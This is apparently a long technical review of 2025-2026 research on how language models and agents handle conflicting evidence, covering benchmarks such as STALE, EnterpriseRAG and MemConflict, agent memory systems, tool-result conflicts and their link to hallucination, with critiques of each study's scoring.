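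| Model | Both sources right | Graph wrong | Text wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.3 | 32.1 | 51.9 |
| o3-mini | 86.9 | 38.0 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 32.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 | 7.6 | 52.4 |

All 12 models did worse with a wrong graph than with wrong text, which suggests that they gave more weight to the graph's short, explicit statements. Some of the drop comes from exact-match scoring. When asked where Richard Nixon died, GPT-4o answered "Los Angeles, New York City", which gets no credit although it includes the right city. Like the "competing" contexts in GRACE (Pham and Tran), these questions put a right and a wrong answer side by side. The evidence gives little indication of which is right, so a model has to rely largely on what it learned in training.

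Zhao and colleagues found that 11 of the 12 models handled a wrong graph better when asked to reason step by step. But reasoning also made text more persuasive. On the Nixon question, GPT-4o decided that the passage was more reliable because of its "detailed context" and wrongly answered "Los Angeles".

The researchers then tried a method called XoT, in which the model first lists every possible answer with a short explanation and then chooses among them. On the questions in the table, XoT raised GPT-4o's score from 32.7% to 43.1% when the graph was wrong but lowered it from 46.6% to 41.9% when the text was wrong. o3-mini lost almost 14 points when the text was wrong. XoT did better on a separate set of 430 questions that required both sources, where it raised GPT-4o's score whether the graph or the text was wrong.

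### Bias towards earlier passages

The other three types in CONTEXTCONFLICT call for a summary that covers every passage. In *ambiguity* conflicts, the passages describe different things with the same name, such as a musician and a rugby player both called Peter Cusack. In *perspective* conflicts, they present opposing views, for example on whether to lengthen the school day. In *granularity* conflicts, they give compatible answers at different levels of detail.

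For these, Yang and colleagues devised a balance score, which measures how evenly a response draws on the supplied passages. A small separate model estimates how probable the response is, word by word, given different combinations of passages. A passage's contribution, called its Shapley value, is the average increase in the logarithm of that probability when the passage is added to combinations of the others.

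Suppose a response draws on two passages, A and B. Passage A raises the estimate by 1.3 on its own and by 1.1 when B is already there, an average of 1.2. Passage B raises it by 0.5 on its own and by 0.3 when A is already there, an average of 0.4. A's share of the total is therefore 75% and B's is 25%.

The balance score is a Gini coefficient, the measure economists use for inequality of income, scaled to run from 0 for equal shares to 1 when a single passage has everything. With *n* passages and shares *p*₁ to *p*ₙ in increasing order, it is

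Balance = [1 ÷ (*n* − 1)] × Σ (2*i* − *n* − 1) × *p*ᵢ.

For two passages, this is the larger share minus the smaller, or 0.5 in the example. Yang and colleagues report it as a percentage, and the models scored between 20.2% and 41.5%, so none used its passages evenly. On 108 responses, the measure agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was only moderate (kappa of about 0.5). A low score doesn't show that a summary is accurate, since a summary can draw evenly on its passages and misreport them all.

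In all seven models, earlier passages tended to contribute more. The most extreme case was Llama-3.1-8B on ambiguity conflicts, where the first passage had a 69.0% share. Those questions have about three passages each, so an even split would give each passage roughly a third. In the same model, the first passage's share was 38.4% on granularity conflicts and 35.0% on perspective conflicts, which have about five passages on average.

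The first passage might contribute more because of its content, for example if the better-known Peter Cusack usually came first. To test this, Yang and colleagues shuffled the passages. "Evidence 1" still had the largest share, at 59.0% on ambiguity conflicts, and they concluded that position causes the bias. Their conclusion follows if "Evidence 1" means whichever passage comes first after shuffling, but they don't define the label. If the label stayed with the original passage, the result would suggest that content causes the bias.

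Other experiments show more clearly that order matters, though not always in the same direction. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models equal evidence for and against an answer they already held. The models were less likely to abandon that answer when the supporting evidence came first. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), Gemma 4 reliably favoured earlier items, but the effect was about five times as large in some versions of the prompt as in others.

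*Lost at the End* (2026) found that three models that read both images and text preferred the first passage, even when the researchers removed the images. An earlier study using the same questions found that Llama-2-7B preferred the last passage. Zhao and colleagues also found that the effect of order varied by model. They gave models a wrong knowledge graph and scored the answers on a measure that gives partial credit. When the correct evidence came first, Qwen3-8B scored about 20 points higher, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 8 points lower, and o3-mini's score differed by less than one point.

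An operator therefore can't assume that putting the best document first will help every model.

Yang and colleagues tried to correct the bias inside the model. They ran it on each passage separately and averaged its internal activity to get a neutral reference point. They then ran it on all the passages together and measured how far its activity had moved from that point. They averaged this difference over a fifth of the samples to get a direction for the correction, which they added to the model's activity at every step of later answers. The method doesn't require retraining the model or knowing the correct answers.

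On Llama-3.1-8B, the correction raised accuracy on temporal conflicts from 19.5% to 38.7% and on inferential conflicts from 24.8% to 37.0%. The balance score on ambiguity conflicts, where lower is better, improved from 41.5 to 30.8. The gains were less consistent on GPT-OSS-20B, where accuracy rose by 10 points on inferential conflicts but by less than one point on temporal conflicts. Its balance score on granularity conflicts worsened from 21.8 to 24.0. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, so customers of closed commercial models can't use it. The researchers didn't test it on models larger than 20 billion parameters.

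### Reporting a conflict in business documents

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models report conflicts while following the many instructions that a business might give. The researchers built 983 test samples from 491 real questions in company logs in China, covering fields such as energy, medicine and law. Of these samples, 309 contain a factual conflict; 27 of the conflicts occurred naturally, and the researchers planted the other 282.

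A language model planted each conflict. Given the question and the correct passages, it changed a fact such as a number, date or name, and wrote a natural-sounding passage on the same topic containing the altered fact. It also recorded which original passage the new one contradicted. Experts then checked the samples. On average, models recognised 36.0% of the natural conflicts and 32.2% of the planted ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 27 natural cases, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

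An answer counted as recognising a conflict only if it explicitly described the disagreement, so a model that silently chose the right source failed. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the most conflicts, at 44.3%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 42.3%. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 26.9% and GPT-4.1 recognised 18.5%. Newer models have since replaced all four.

This rule is stricter than Cattan and colleagues' guidance for outdated information. In one of Miao and colleagues' examples, an internal memo schedules a meeting for 28 October and a website notice says the company has moved it to 29 October. An answer that gave only the new date would help the user but fail the test. The recognition rates therefore measure how often models disclose conflicts, not how often they get the answer wrong.

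Some samples included an instruction on what to do when sources conflict, such as presenting both and citing them. All 13 models recognised conflicts significantly more often in these samples. The instruction was not assigned at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gain, but adding such an instruction is easy to try.

The instruction would be one of many, since each question came with an average of about eight requirements on matters such as format, tone and citations. In a separate set of 447 samples with irrelevant documents, the best model met 83.8% of individual requirements, but only 26.8% of its answers met all of them. Multiplication predicts most of this 57-point gap, because a model that met each of eight requirements independently 83.8% of the time would meet all eight in 0.838⁸, or about 24%, of its answers. Miao and colleagues instead treat the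 gap as a failure to coordinate instructions. The gap shows why an agent with a long list of rules may often break at least one, but it doesn't measure how models handle conflicts.

More recent models also leave out contrary evidence when they write longer texts. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B web pages on 100 controversial questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on each question. They split the reports into individual claims and compared every claim with every page. Between 51% and 54% of the claims were supported by one page and contradicted by another. A claim that acknowledged both sides would have counted as supported by both pages.

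Asking the models to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts lowered these rates by at most two percentage points. Detailed rules worked no better, and with Qwen3-32B the rate rose. The scoring may explain some of this. If a report says that one source found a benefit and then that another found none, the method can count two one-sided claims even though the report as a whole is balanced.

Showing a model the specific conflicts in its sources helped more. Liu and colleagues had models answer questions about common misconceptions from Google results, check their answers for conflicts and then answer again. On the 221 questions where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had conflicts, it corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 Mini gained less, correcting 16 answers and getting 8 wrong that it had first got right. In Singapore, importing and selling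 chewing gum is illegal but chewing it isn't. One model got this right at first, but the check made it change its answer because several pages stated that chewing was illegal too.

### Choosing the response before writing it

A system can also decide how to respond before the generator starts to write. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) proposes a small classifier that sorts questions using a language model's internal signals. The system answers if the documents support a single answer, refuses if they support none and reports a conflict if they support several. This would stop a model from silently choosing between the shop's two returns pages. But the system would still treat the outdated page as an equal alternative unless a later step compared the dates.

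Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, make a similar choice by calculating how much the passages disagree. A small model scores how strongly each passage supports each possible answer and leaves the remainder undecided. Suppose the shop's old page gives 0.9 support to 30 days, with 0.1 undecided. The new page is less clearly worded and gives 0.6 to 14 days, with 0.4 undecided. Multiplying these values gives four combinations:

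- the pages support different answers: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54
- only the old page supports an answer, 30 days: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36
- only the new page supports an answer, 14 days: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06
- both pages are undecided: 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

A standard method, Dempster's rule, discards the 0.54 of conflict and rescales the rest. Support for 30 days rises to 0.36 ÷ 0.46, or 0.78, so the system would look fairly sure of the wrong answer. Hossain and colleagues instead add some or all of the conflict to the uncertainty. If they add all of it, uncertainty becomes 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58, and support for 30 days stays at 0.36. Their system answers directly when uncertainty is low and otherwise explains the disagreement or abstains.

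On ambiguous questions from CRAG, a standard test of retrieval systems, this approach resolved 51.2% of conflicts, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG. The hallucination rate fell from 45.3% to 34.8%, an estimate that Hossain and colleagues adjusted using human checks. Both rates leave much room for improvement, and the answers came from Llama-3-70B, an old model by current standards. The calculation measures only how strongly the passages support each answer, so a clearly worded old page can still outweigh a vague new one.

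## Outdated memories and conflicting tool results in agents

After a conversation, an agent with long-term memory extracts statements that may matter later, such as where the user lives, and stores them as dated entries. When the user returns, the agent retrieves the entries most similar to the new request and adds them to the model's prompt. An entry can therefore reach the model months after it stopped being true.

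### How an old entry survives a change

A memory system can first replace an outdated entry when new information arrives, but only if it detects that both statements describe the same fact. If both stay in the store, a similarity search has little basis for choosing between them, because both mention the subject of the question. In *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent memory, the search returned the outdated version of real facts 53% of the time.

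Correcting an entry may not be enough, because the agent may already have drawn conclusions from it and stored those too. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this on 462 questions. When the researchers corrected a fact but left an old conclusion in memory, accuracy was 90.7%. Removing the conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same form and length raised accuracy to 99.1%, so the harm came from the conclusion's content rather than the extra text.

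A model can also answer with an outdated value when both the old and the new value are in its context. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that even frontier reasoning models sometimes did this. In open models, the researchers could often read the new value from the model's internal activity while it answered with the old one. They traced the error in Qwen and Pythia models to attention, which favoured the old values as the model produced its answer.

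### The cyclist with a broken leg

These errors are hardest to prevent when nobody says that anything has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that he enjoys cycling to work every day, then writes months later that he has broken his leg. He doesn't mention cycling the second time, so a search for contradictory statements would find nothing. If he then asks for a commuting plan, a similarity search will tend to find the cycling entry, because it resembles the request more closely than the injury does, and the agent may plan a bike ride despite his broken leg.

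Their benchmark, STALE, contains 400 such scenarios, split evenly between two types. In a *co-referential* conflict (Type I), both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lived in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In a *propagated* conflict (Type II), a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as the broken leg undermines the belief that the user cycles to work.

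Chao and colleagues placed each pair of conversations in a history of up to 150,000 tokens and asked three questions about it, 1,200 in all. For the cyclist, they would be:

- *Recognising the change:* does the user still cycle to work?
- *Resisting a false premise:* since the user rides every day, can you write a bike maintenance plan?
- *Acting on the update:* can you suggest a commuting plan for this week?

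The table gives the percentage of satisfactory answers, with Type I before the slash and Type II after it. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the other rows are models that read the history directly.

| System | Recognising the change | Resisting a false premise | Acting on the update | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
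| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the highest of the models that Chao and colleagues evaluated, though developers have since released stronger ones. It recognised 92% of Type I changes when asked directly but challenged only 30% of the requests that assumed the old state. Users routinely build assumptions into their requests, so testing with direct questions overestimates how well an agent will cope in practice.

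Some of the scoring is open to dispute. A bike maintenance plan that ignores the owner's injury fails, even though it is less harmful than a cycling route and the bike still needs maintenance while the owner recovers. One Type II scenario treats a bark scorpion found in a boot during relentless dry heat as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a careful assistant might first ask whether the user was travelling. The automatic judge agreed with human judgements 95.8% of the time, which suggests that it applies the scoring rules correctly but does not show that the rules are sound.

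Chao and colleagues also examined at which stage outdated entries survived in LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. When new evidence arrived, LightMem retrieved the three most closely related entries. These included the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries for an update. Most outdated entries therefore survived the update stage even when LightMem had retrieved them.

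When a question mentioned the old state, retrieval ranked the old evidence first at least 84% of the time. This fell to 25.5% for open requests, such as the one for a commuting plan. But even when the new evidence was among the 20 entries retrieved for these requests, 78.6% of the answers failed.

### Revising memory as new information arrives

Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, a prototype that tries to settle conflicts before anyone asks a question. It files each entry under a category such as health or commuting. When a new conversation suggests a change, it looks for old entries in the same category and in other categories the change could affect. A language model then decides whether to keep each entry, mark it as outdated, replace it or treat the current state as unknown.

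In the cyclist's case, the injury changes the health category, and the system also checks commuting because an injury can affect travel. It can then mark the daily bike ride as outdated. When the user later asks for a plan, the model can treat only active entries as current facts about him. If his new way of getting to work is unknown, the system prevents the model from assuming he still cycles.

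With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the improvement came from recognising changes and resisting false premises. On requests that required acting on the update, CUPMem did much better than GPT-4o-mini alone but worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system. The same team designed the CUPMem prototype and the benchmark, though they fixed CUPMem's categories before the evaluation and defined them separately from the benchmark's topics.

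Sun and He (2026) offer an explanation for the weak results on acting in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*. Suppose a user has moved from Seattle to Austin and asks for weekend ideas. A draft answer can include outings near Seattle without stating that the user lives there, so a checker that compares the draft's claims with memory may find nothing to correct. A checker using GPT-5.5 caught outdated assumptions in 88% of answers to direct questions and all answers to questions with a false premise, but only 38% of answers to open requests.

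StateAuditor takes a list of what has changed and checks the draft response against the current value of each item. It scored 73.6% on STALE, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version and 39.5% for the same drafts without an audit. But in a test where nothing had changed, the full system also rewrote 80% of responses, mostly by adding questions for the user to confirm. A version that only repaired outdated assumptions rewrote 3% in the same test and scored 72.3% on STALE, which makes it the better choice for most assistants.

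In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a similar record of the current state to six existing memory and retrieval systems. Accuracy on their 234 scenarios rose by 32 to 67 percentage points. Part of that gain came from giving the model more text. Compared with a control of the same length and cost, the record's structure accounted for 15 to 32 points.

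*TRACE* (2026) reports scores of about 90% on two groups of STALE's Type II scenarios, using a Gemini model. Its test conditions were probably easier than those of the original test, since a comparison method called Static scored 70% to 78% on the same groups, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on Type II in the original.

### From an outdated note to a wrong action

An agent can act on an outdated belief without stating it. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) scored models on what they did rather than what they wrote. They tested four Qwen3 models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and counted how often each chose an outdated option, such as a room or airline. In one scenario, the agent had to book a meeting room when the calendar gave Room B but an outdated stored note gave Room A.

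When the prompt contained only the outdated note, with nothing to show it was outdated, the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time. When the prompt also contained the calendar entry, the three larger models never followed the old note in its plain form. The result reversed when the researchers made the note look more recent and otherwise more believable. In the most misleading version, the largest model followed the note every time and the smallest did so 63% of the time.

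The date had the largest effect. Dating the note even one day later than the calendar entry was enough to have this effect, and a separate test confirmed that the larger models read the dates correctly. They were following a sensible rule, trusting the newest information, but the date was false. A real memory system could accidentally create the same problem if it rewrote an old entry and gave it the current date. Resolving the conflict before prompting the model brought accuracy close to 100% at all four sizes. These were small models that received the calendar entry as text instead of calling a live tool, so the rates may not apply to commercial agents.

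Notes an agent made earlier in a task can also mislead it. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave two small Qwen models tasks in which a lock determined which commands were allowed, and the lock's state could change during the task. Keeping the models' earlier reasoning in the prompt helped until a later event made part of it wrong. Models that didn't reason again before acting then responded little to the event. Reasoning again led the models to adjust their actions to the change, but giving them an accurate table of the current state did not have the same effect.

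A user's stored wishes sometimes conflict with an agent's "skills", which are written procedures for carrying out a task. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested such conflicts and found that agents followed the skill in 28% to 97% of runs, depending on the model and the kind of conflict. The models differed most when a skill required an irreversible action that the user's memory forbade. GPT-OSS-20B followed the memory in 72% of these runs, usually by declining to act, whereas two Llama models tended to follow the skill. Swapping one model for another could therefore change whether an agent deletes a user's files, even if the instructions stay the same.

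### When the newest entry isn't the right one

Many remedies for outdated memory favour the latest statement, but later statements can be mistaken, and two different statements can both be true. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, tested six memory systems on three kinds of conflict:

- *Dynamic:* the user's situation has changed, so the later entry is right.
- *Static:* a later remark contradicts a stable fact, such as a birthplace, so the earlier entry is right.
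- *Conditional:* both entries are right in different circumstances, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

The researchers simulated 12 users, each with a history of about 52 conversations and 124 questions on average. They also added similar facts about the user's friends and relatives as distractions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Memory system | Dynamic | Static | Conditional |
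|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36.0 | 26.4 | 71.2 |
| LangMem | 49.7 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Letta | 39.6 | 22.2 | 84.4 |
| MemOS | 37.9 | 43.8 | 84.5 |
| Mem0 | 12.2 | 19.4 | 76.7 |
| Memobase | 40.6 | 41.7 | 24.3 |

LangMem was the best at following changes but the worst at keeping apart preferences that apply in different circumstances, a difference that a single "memory" score would hide. The low static scores warrant some caution because the benchmark is designed to count the later remark as false. In a real conversation, a user who gives a different birthplace may be correcting an earlier mistake, so the agent would do better to ask which is correct.

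Tao and colleagues also found that all six systems answered less accurately when conflicting entries were 20 to 25 conversations apart than when they were 5 to 10 apart. At the longer distance, the systems were less likely to retrieve the right entry, and they ranked it lower when they did. Tao and colleagues suggest that a system can more easily connect two entries when few unrelated conversations separate them. The experiment had only 12 simulated users, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

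When most systems answered incorrectly, it was usually because they hadn't retrieved the right entry among their three results. LangMem was an exception on dynamic conflicts. It retrieved the right entry for 78.4% of those questions but answered only 49.7% correctly, so better search alone would not have fixed the problem.

A personal agent may also draw on sources that are wrong in predictable ways. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) simulated 480 people, each with a profile, planner, daily self-report, activity log and device log. Planners overstated what people would do, self-reports exaggerated exercise and sleep, and device logs had gaps. Using 18 questions per person and four random versions of the data gave 34,560 test cases.

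A majority vote among the sources was about 69% accurate. Choosing the most reliable source for each question raised accuracy to 77.3%, because several biased sources can outvote an accurate one. The best method learned from labelled examples how each source tends to err and reached 80.3%, compared with 70.0% for the best language model given only a prompt.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a planner and a self-report indicate that someone exercises often, but a device log indicates that she rarely does. Past data show the following:

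| Report | Frequency among people who exercise often | Frequency among people who rarely exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Planner indicates "often" | 90% | 70% |
| Self-report indicates "often" | 90% | 60% |
| Device log indicates "rarely" | 10% | 80% |

If both groups are equally common and the sources err independently, the weight for "often" is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the weight for "rarely" is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.336. The probability of "rarely" is 0.336 ÷ (0.081 + 0.336), or about 81%, even though two of the three sources are evidence for "often".

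The trained method also made better use of abstention. It answered 78.3% of the questions and got 85.3% of those right, while the best language model answered 95.4% and got 71.0% of those right. GPT-5.4 was still about nine points behind when given the same extracted values as the trained method, so misreading the documents wasn't its main difficulty. The comparison favours the trained method, though, because it learned from labelled people in the same simulation. A real agent would rarely have verified records of how its user had behaved.

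### What a "forgetting" score measures

Some benchmarks test little more than whether a model keeps the newest statement. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) audits the conflict questions in MemoryAgentBench, which researchers interpret as a test of "selective forgetting". The model receives a numbered list of 455 to 18,332 facts, some of which contradict earlier ones, and the prompt instructs it to trust the higher-numbered statement. Half of the 800 questions require a single fact, and half require a chain of facts.

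Pakhomov and Nijkamp wrote a simple program that applies this rule without a language model. It recognises 35 sentence patterns, keeps the last statement about each property of each subject, and looks up the answer, following a chain of up to six facts if necessary. It answered 642 questions (80.25%) correctly, including 94.0% of the single-fact questions and 66.5% of the chained ones. It scored 74.5% overall on the three lists that they hadn't used to develop it.

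The program missed 158 questions, 13 of which depended on sentences it couldn't read. For another 78, the benchmark's rule could still lead to the expected answer, but the program didn't find it. For the remaining 67, the rule could not lead to the expected answer, because that answer depended on a statement that a later one had replaced. One of these questions requires the capital of India. Statement 158 gives New Delhi, and statement 341 gives Grosseto, a town in Italy. Under the rule, the later statement replaces the earlier one, so the answer is Grosseto, but the benchmark accepts only New Delhi.

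A system that discarded every replaced statement would therefore lose marks on these 67 questions, while one that kept using old statements could gain marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 84.7% of the questions that the program solved but 10.4% of these 67. The 67 include 34 of the 100 chained questions on the longest list, so a system that followed the rule perfectly would score at most about 66% on those 100. A low score on those chained questions can't show that a model is bad at forgetting.

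High scores on the single-fact questions are also weak evidence of a special ability. In *TEPA* (2026), replacing each old fact with the latest one scored 89.0% on the shortest list of single-fact questions, the same as a more elaborate method for withdrawing outdated memories.

The audit doesn't account for all of the models' errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 200 mistakes, 98 of them on questions that the simple program answered correctly. For 496 questions, a retrieval agent built on GPT-4o-mini found every statement the program had used, but it answered only 262 of those questions correctly. However, the overall score doesn't separate errors caused by outdated facts from those caused by long lists or chains of reasoning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test any systems that organise their memories, so their findings apply to such systems only by analogy. Their program would not have helped the cyclist,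 because his latest statement about commuting was still that he rode to work every day.

### When a tool contradicts the model

A tool result can conflict with what the model learned in training, which researchers call a tool-memory conflict. "Memory" here means knowledge held in the model's parameters, not stored notes. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked models to answer questions first from their own knowledge and then with tools only. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted in 14.1% of cases, and the rates for six other models ranged from 15.3% to 83.2%. The paper reports an average of 49.8%, but the seven rates in its table average 39.9%.

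Whether the tool or the model was right more often depended on the model. When GPT-4o's own answer conflicted with the tool's, the tool was right about half the time, GPT-4o was right about a fifth of the time, and neither was right in the remaining cases. Qwen-2.5-72B's own answers were right more often than the tool's. A working tool can still return a wrong answer if the model chooses the wrong tool or enters the wrong values.

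Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, controlled whether the tool was right. They recorded each model's own answer to 542 factual questions, then gave it either a correct or an incorrect tool result. Four models trained to follow instructions, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, produced these results:

| Model's own answer | Tool result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Kept the right answer in 6.5–17.1% of cases |
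| Wrong | Right | Followed the tool in 86.0–93.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Repeated the tool's error in 78.4–86.0% |

In a single test, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B behaved similarly, keeping its right answer in 21% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B followed the same wrong value 35 percentage points less often when it appeared as a retrieved passage instead of a tool result, although three of the five models tested showed no clear difference. Tests that use only documents may therefore underestimate how readily some agents accept wrong results from a tool.

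Two annotators examined 120 responses that followed a wrong tool result. None of the responses mentioned that the result disagreed with the answer the model had given without the tool. The researchers had asked for the final answer in a fixed format, which may have discouraged explanations. Even so, a user reading those responses would have had no sign of the disagreement.

Warning Llama-3.1-8B that the tool might be unreliable increased the share of right answers it kept by 13 percentage points. But the warning also made it 7 points less likely to follow correct results and 61 points less likely to abstain when the tool returned an error message. Further training made Gemma-2-9B better both at keeping right answers and at following correct tool results. The same training mostly made Mistral-7B less likely to follow any tool result, right or wrong. A developer who measured only resistance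 to wrong results would have judged the training successful for both models.

Models don't defer to tools in every kind of task. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined more than 32,000 attempts at mathematics problems in which models could use tools. In 40% to 60% of the wrong attempts, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output, and in over half of the conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. A model may be less likely to abandon an answer it has just worked out than a fact it has recalled, because it has reasoning to support the answer. But the two studies used different models, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

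### Disagreement within a team of agents

Conflicts can also arise between agents that work together, and some researchers argue that a few of them are useful. In *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025) built programming teams with a project manager, three coders and an agent that ran the code. They compared teams that used a single model with teams in which two coders used other models, assuming that different models hold slightly different knowledge.

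Mixed teams solved more problems when the original model was LLaMA or InternLM, but slightly fewer when it was Qwen. Ju and colleagues conclude that mild conflicts improve teamwork, but differences in coding ability could also explain the results, and more simply. Qwen was the strongest coder, so the LLaMA and InternLM teams each gained a stronger member, while the Qwen team gained two weaker ones. The experiment didn't separate the benefit of disagreement from the benefit of adding a stronger model.

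The researchers then gave one coder a specific false belief, for example that Python removes duplicates from a list with "distinct()" instead of "set()". The team's success rate hardly changed. For Qwen it was 71.5% without the false belief and between 71.0% and 71.7% with it, depending on how they introduced the belief. The teams often avoided the disputed function and solved the problem another way. But performance collapsed once there were too many false beliefs.

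Programming favours this kind of recovery because there are many ways to write a working program, and an invented function fails when the code runs. Support agents that disagreed about a returns period would have only one correct answer to find and no such test to expose a wrong one. The models tested were also small and are now old.

Agents that share a memory also need a rule for conflicting entries. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared a rule that keeps the last entry with one that weighs confidence, recency and trust and can leave a conflict undecided. The more cautious rule reduced wrong overwrites on two of the three test sets. But it left many conflicts open, and on one set it settled only 39.9% of all cases correctly, compared with 56.8% for keeping the last entry. Leaving a conflict open protects the memory from a wrong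 entry, but another agent that needs the fact still has to decide what to do.

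## How much hallucination conflicts explain

Researchers often write that knowledge conflicts cause hallucination, which can mean several things. Adding a conflict to a prompt makes some models give more wrong answers. The most direct test found no resemblance between a model's internal activity when it meets a conflict and when it hallucinates, but couldn't rule one out. Nobody appears to have measured what share of a deployed agent's errors comes from conflicts.

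### Errors after a planted conflict

The best evidence of a causal link comes from experiments that change the context but keep the question and the model the same, as Pham and Tran did with GRACE. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design to study models that follow a skill, a written procedure for a task. In one example, a user asks for an authentic tiramisu, the skill allows only vegan ingredients, and a retrieved recipe calls for three eggs and mascarpone cheese. Jiang and colleagues call an answer that includes the eggs a procedural hallucination because it breaks the skill, even though the recipe isn't false. The answer counts as an error only because their benchmark, SourceClash, gives the skill precedence over the retrieved text.

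SourceClash has 1,271 invented tasks from ten fields, including finance, law and medicine, and each task appears in five versions. The prompts told the models to follow the skill and reject anything that contradicted it. The table gives the average results for nine models:

| What the model received | Valid answers |
|---|---|
| Skill and conflicting text | 25.7% |
| Skill and text that restates it | 78.2% |
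| Skill and compatible text with an extra detail | 72.8% |
| Skill only | 32.7% |
| Neutral text, no skill | 1.4% |

Most of the drop of about 50 points that Jiang and colleagues emphasise between supporting and conflicting text arises because supporting text raises scores. The models did poorly even with the skill alone, and conflicting text lowered that result by only 7 points. The harm varied by model. Llama-2-13B fell from 39.6% with the skill alone to 14.8% with conflicting text, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 24.3% in both cases and Llama-3.1-70B did slightly better with the conflicting text.

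Some of the failures may be scoring errors. A program accepts an answer if it contains the required phrases and no forbidden ones. "Mascarpone cheese" is a forbidden phrase for the tiramisu, so a model that wrote "leave out the mascarpone cheese" would fail. The program's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 91% of 300 answers, though the annotators worked from the same lists of phrases.

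Most of the errors showed traces of the conflicting text. On 219 tasks set aside for testing, Llama-3-8B gave 181 invalid answers, 149 of which contained a forbidden phrase. Qwen3-14B gave 163 invalid answers, 126 of which contained one. About a fifth of the failures were of another kind, such as leaving out a required phrase.

Jiang and colleagues also intervened inside the models to see how the conflict caused errors. In attention, weights determine how much each earlier word counts, and value vectors carry the information that the model takes from it. When the researchers replaced both with those from a run with supporting text, the models favoured the valid answer more strongly. Replacing only the value vectors produced 65% to 83% of this effect, while replacing only the weights produced 8.5% to 15%. The harm therefore came more from the information the models took from earlier words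 than from how much weight they gave each word.

The intervention raised the share of full answers that were valid from 17.4% to 23.3% in Llama-3-8B and from 25.6% to 31.1% in Qwen3-14B. Comparable random changes had almost no effect. These small gains are evidence that the conflict caused some of the errors.

Knowledge conflicts can cause errors that are not hallucinations. Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus or Conflict?*, gave eight models passages with real disagreements about climate and health. The models generally gave answers that appeared in the passages but left out other correct ones. A reply that gives only one side of a scientific dispute is incomplete, though it may contain nothing false or unsupported. Some models instead tried to reconcile passages that contradicted each other, which is more likely to produce a false statement.

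### Comparing conflicts and hallucinations inside a model

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Yang and colleagues used probes to look for conflicting passages. If a probe predicts the right labels for new examples, the activity contains information related to those labels, though the model may not use it.

In *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2025) reasoned that if conflicts cause hallucinations, a probe that detects one should also detect the other. They first trained probes on the activity of LLaMA-3-8B as it read questions from NQ-Swap. This dataset pairs each question with an ordinary passage and a copy in which a different name or other detail replaces the answer. At the best layers, the probes told the two kinds of passage apart about 80% of the time.

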